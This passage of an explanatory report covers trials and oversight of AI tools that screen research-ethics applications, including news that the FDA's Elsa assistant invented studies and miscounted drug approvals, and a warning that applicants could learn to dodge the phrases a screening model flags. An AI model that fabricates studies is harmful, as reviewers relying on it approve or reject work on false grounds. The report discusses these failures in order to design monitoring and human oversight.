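A computer randomly assigns each new application to review with or without the model's list of flags, so any change in the rules affects both groups equally. All applications from one research team should go to the same group, because the team may apply lessons from one decision letter to its next application. The main bias comes from reviewers, who may apply what they learn from the model's lists to applications without one, making the model look less useful than it is. The comparison of speed can be biased in the model's favour, because applications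 without a list may have to wait while reviewers check flags on the others.

The trial needs about 2,400 applications to detect a rise from 83% to 92% in the share of serious defects found, because each group must contain about 240 defective applications. That is four years' work for the invented committee and about 60% of what all British committees handled in 2025. Somebody must also reread every application to find the defects that reviewers missed, which takes 4,800 hours. Without the rereading, the committees could still compare how many defective applications reviewers catch in each group, since randomisation gives both groups about the same number. They would then need about 16,300 applications, or four years' work for the entire British system, because the difference to detect would be between 16.7% and 18.3% of all applications.

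Staggered introduction suits an organisation that intends to give every committee the tool. Ten committees might start without it, and every two months two of them, chosen by lot, would begin using it. Over the year, reviews with the model come later on average than reviews without it, so any general trend can be mistaken for an effect of the model. Suppose review times are falling by one day every two months for unrelated reasons. Simply comparing all reviews with the model to all reviews without it would overstate the time the model saves by 2.3 days. The analysis has to compare committees within the same two months, and with only ten committees that estimate may be imprecise.

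Randomising applications is the better choice where committees can cooperate, because contamination between the groups is more likely to hide a real benefit than to produce a false one. A committee working alone can still randomise, but it should treat the result as evidence only about time and workload.

### What regulators have tested

Regulators introduced AI tools before anyone had published trials of this kind. In January 2025, webinar slides from the MHRA (2025) listed 17 possible uses, from office productivity to decision-making. The agency was turning some prototypes into live services while still writing its internal rules for AI.

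The MHRA's clinical trials unit now has two tools. The Knowledge Hub shows assessors common problems in past applications. The other checks manufacturing documents and, according to the MHRA, takes seconds instead of hours. The agency's announcement gives no error rate for either tool, and the second saves that time only if assessors don't have to repeat its checks. *Side effects from drug interactions to be predicted by AI* (MHRA, 2025) announces ARISE, a £1 million programme that will pilot AI tools for scientific advice, trial assessment and licensing, with people making all final decisions. ARISE could provide error rates if the agency publishes misses and false alarms as well as time saved.

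The US FDA launched its assistant Elsa in June 2025. In the announcement, Marty Makary, then the commissioner, described a "very successful pilot program" with scientific reviewers, but the agency does not appear to have published error rates from it. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that some staff found Elsa accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers.

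Later that month the agency's AI chief, Jeremy Walsh, said that Elsa could hallucinate, but not when it worked from a document library and had to cite it. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported the remark in *FDA* (2025). Requiring a citation can ensure that the cited document exists, but not that it supports the claim.

In July CNN interviewed six current and former FDA employees. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three had found Elsa useful for tasks such as meeting notes, and three said it invented studies. Elsa also gave wrong answers when employees asked how many drugs of a certain class were approved for children. NBC Palm Springs' *Your Health Today* (2025) adds that Elsa could not open many of the documents reviewers needed.

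The health department replied that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version. Makary said he had not heard these specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*.

Six interviews are enough to show that a problem occurs but not how often, and some of the complaints may well have concerned an older version. The agency could have settled this by publishing results for the current version, but the public figures mostly measure use. Walsh told RAPS that about 6,000 employees used Elsa each week, and according to Bilodeau, the number of AI uses that the FDA reports rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025. In the invented committee's pilot, figures like these would fill in the row on uptake but not the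 rows on citations and missed defects.

The 2025 reports are poor evidence about today's Elsa, which has changed a great deal since then. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, reports that the FDA replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini and released Elsa 4.0 on 6 May 2026. Staff used to upload documents themselves. The agency is now connecting Elsa to a platform that combines more than 40 of its data systems. The FDA states in its announcement that human experts verify all inputs, analyses and outputs, but it gives no accuracy figures, and no published test has replaced the 2025 reports.

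Verification also takes people. Athni warns that errors could now spread further through the review process, and that sudden staff cuts, such as the roughly 3,500 dismissals in April 2025, could leave too few people to check. In November 2026 the FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau (2026), *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*), and its staff still used AI tools, according to its website. The agency has named a deputy commissioner for technology and AI (RAPS, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*), which may answer the earlier question of who is in charge. The commissioner's post is less settled, since Sara Brenner became acting commissioner again at the start of December (Gardner (2026), *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

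The HRA's 2024 pre-pilot is still the closest thing ethics committees have had to a live test. On 16 November 2026 the authority announced a "New University of Bristol and HRA AI study", listed in HRA's *News and updates* (2026). It is unclear from the title whether the study concerns committees' own work or research projects that use AI. The second is at least as likely, because HRA's *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026), which runs to 2028, is about helping committees review AI research and does not commit to giving them AI tools. Until its subject is clear, the Bristol study cannot count as evidence for such tools.

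### Monitoring after the pilot

A tool still needs testing after it passes a pilot. The MHRA reached this conclusion about medical devices after running the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies try out AI products under the regulator's supervision. Its *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) notes that performance in real use can be difficult to reproduce in controlled settings, which makes monitoring after launch critical. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* adds that users may check a tool less closely as they get used to it being right, so human oversight may not stay equally effective over time.

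An ethics committee can watch for over-reliance in its own records. At the invented committee's pass marks, the model flags 230 applications a year, and 120 of those flags are false. If reviewers start to accept 90% of the flags, or 207, they must be accepting at least 97 false ones. If members agree in advance, staff can also add a known false finding to a few lists each month and remove it before the letter goes out. A rise in the number of these planted findings that reviewers accept is an early warning of over-reliance.

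That method detects only false findings that people accept. To find defects that everyone overlooks, a second person has to keep reading a random sample of applications without the list. Reading five a month would take 120 hours a year, and the sample would include about 12 serious defects, so the committee should pool the results over several years or with other committees. It should also log incidents with the model version and repeat its tests after updates.

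### Telling applicants, and answering for the decision

The committee should tell applicants about the model before they submit, while they can still object. The notice should say what the model checks, which company receives the documents, how long it keeps them, who makes the decision and how to opt out. Applicants who opt out should get the same review at the same speed, because otherwise they don't have a real choice. The committee can publish its test results, including the problems the model missed, but should keep the exact prompt private because WHO has warned that researchers could learn to avoid the phrases that trigger a flag.

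It is less clear whether a letter should mark the queries that appeared first in the model's output. Marking them would help applicants challenge a mistake, but might also lead them to take those queries less seriously. A reasonable compromise is to give every query a passage and a reason that a member has checked, and to tell anyone who asks where a query came from. An applicant who disputes a query should get a fresh reading from someone who has not seen the list.

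The committee should ask applicants to declare their use of AI, and should therefore declare its own use to them. Robinson points out that animal-research applicants have no clear rules on using AI, and warns that this gap could erode public trust in licensing. The HRA plans to clarify what it expects of researchers who use AI to write protocols or information for participants.

The committee remains responsible for the decision, and a named person should be responsible for the tool. That person should keep the configuration record, receive the supplier's notices and be able to switch the model off. Both they and the reviewers need enough time for their work. If an institution buys a model and then cuts the staff who check its output, it has changed the intended use, and the pilot's results no longer apply.

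If the committee approves the HIV study and a participant's partner later reads one of the messages, the chair will have to explain why nobody asked about the phone. The chair won't be able to justify this by saying that the model raised no concerns, because the reviewers were supposed to read the application as if the model did not exist.
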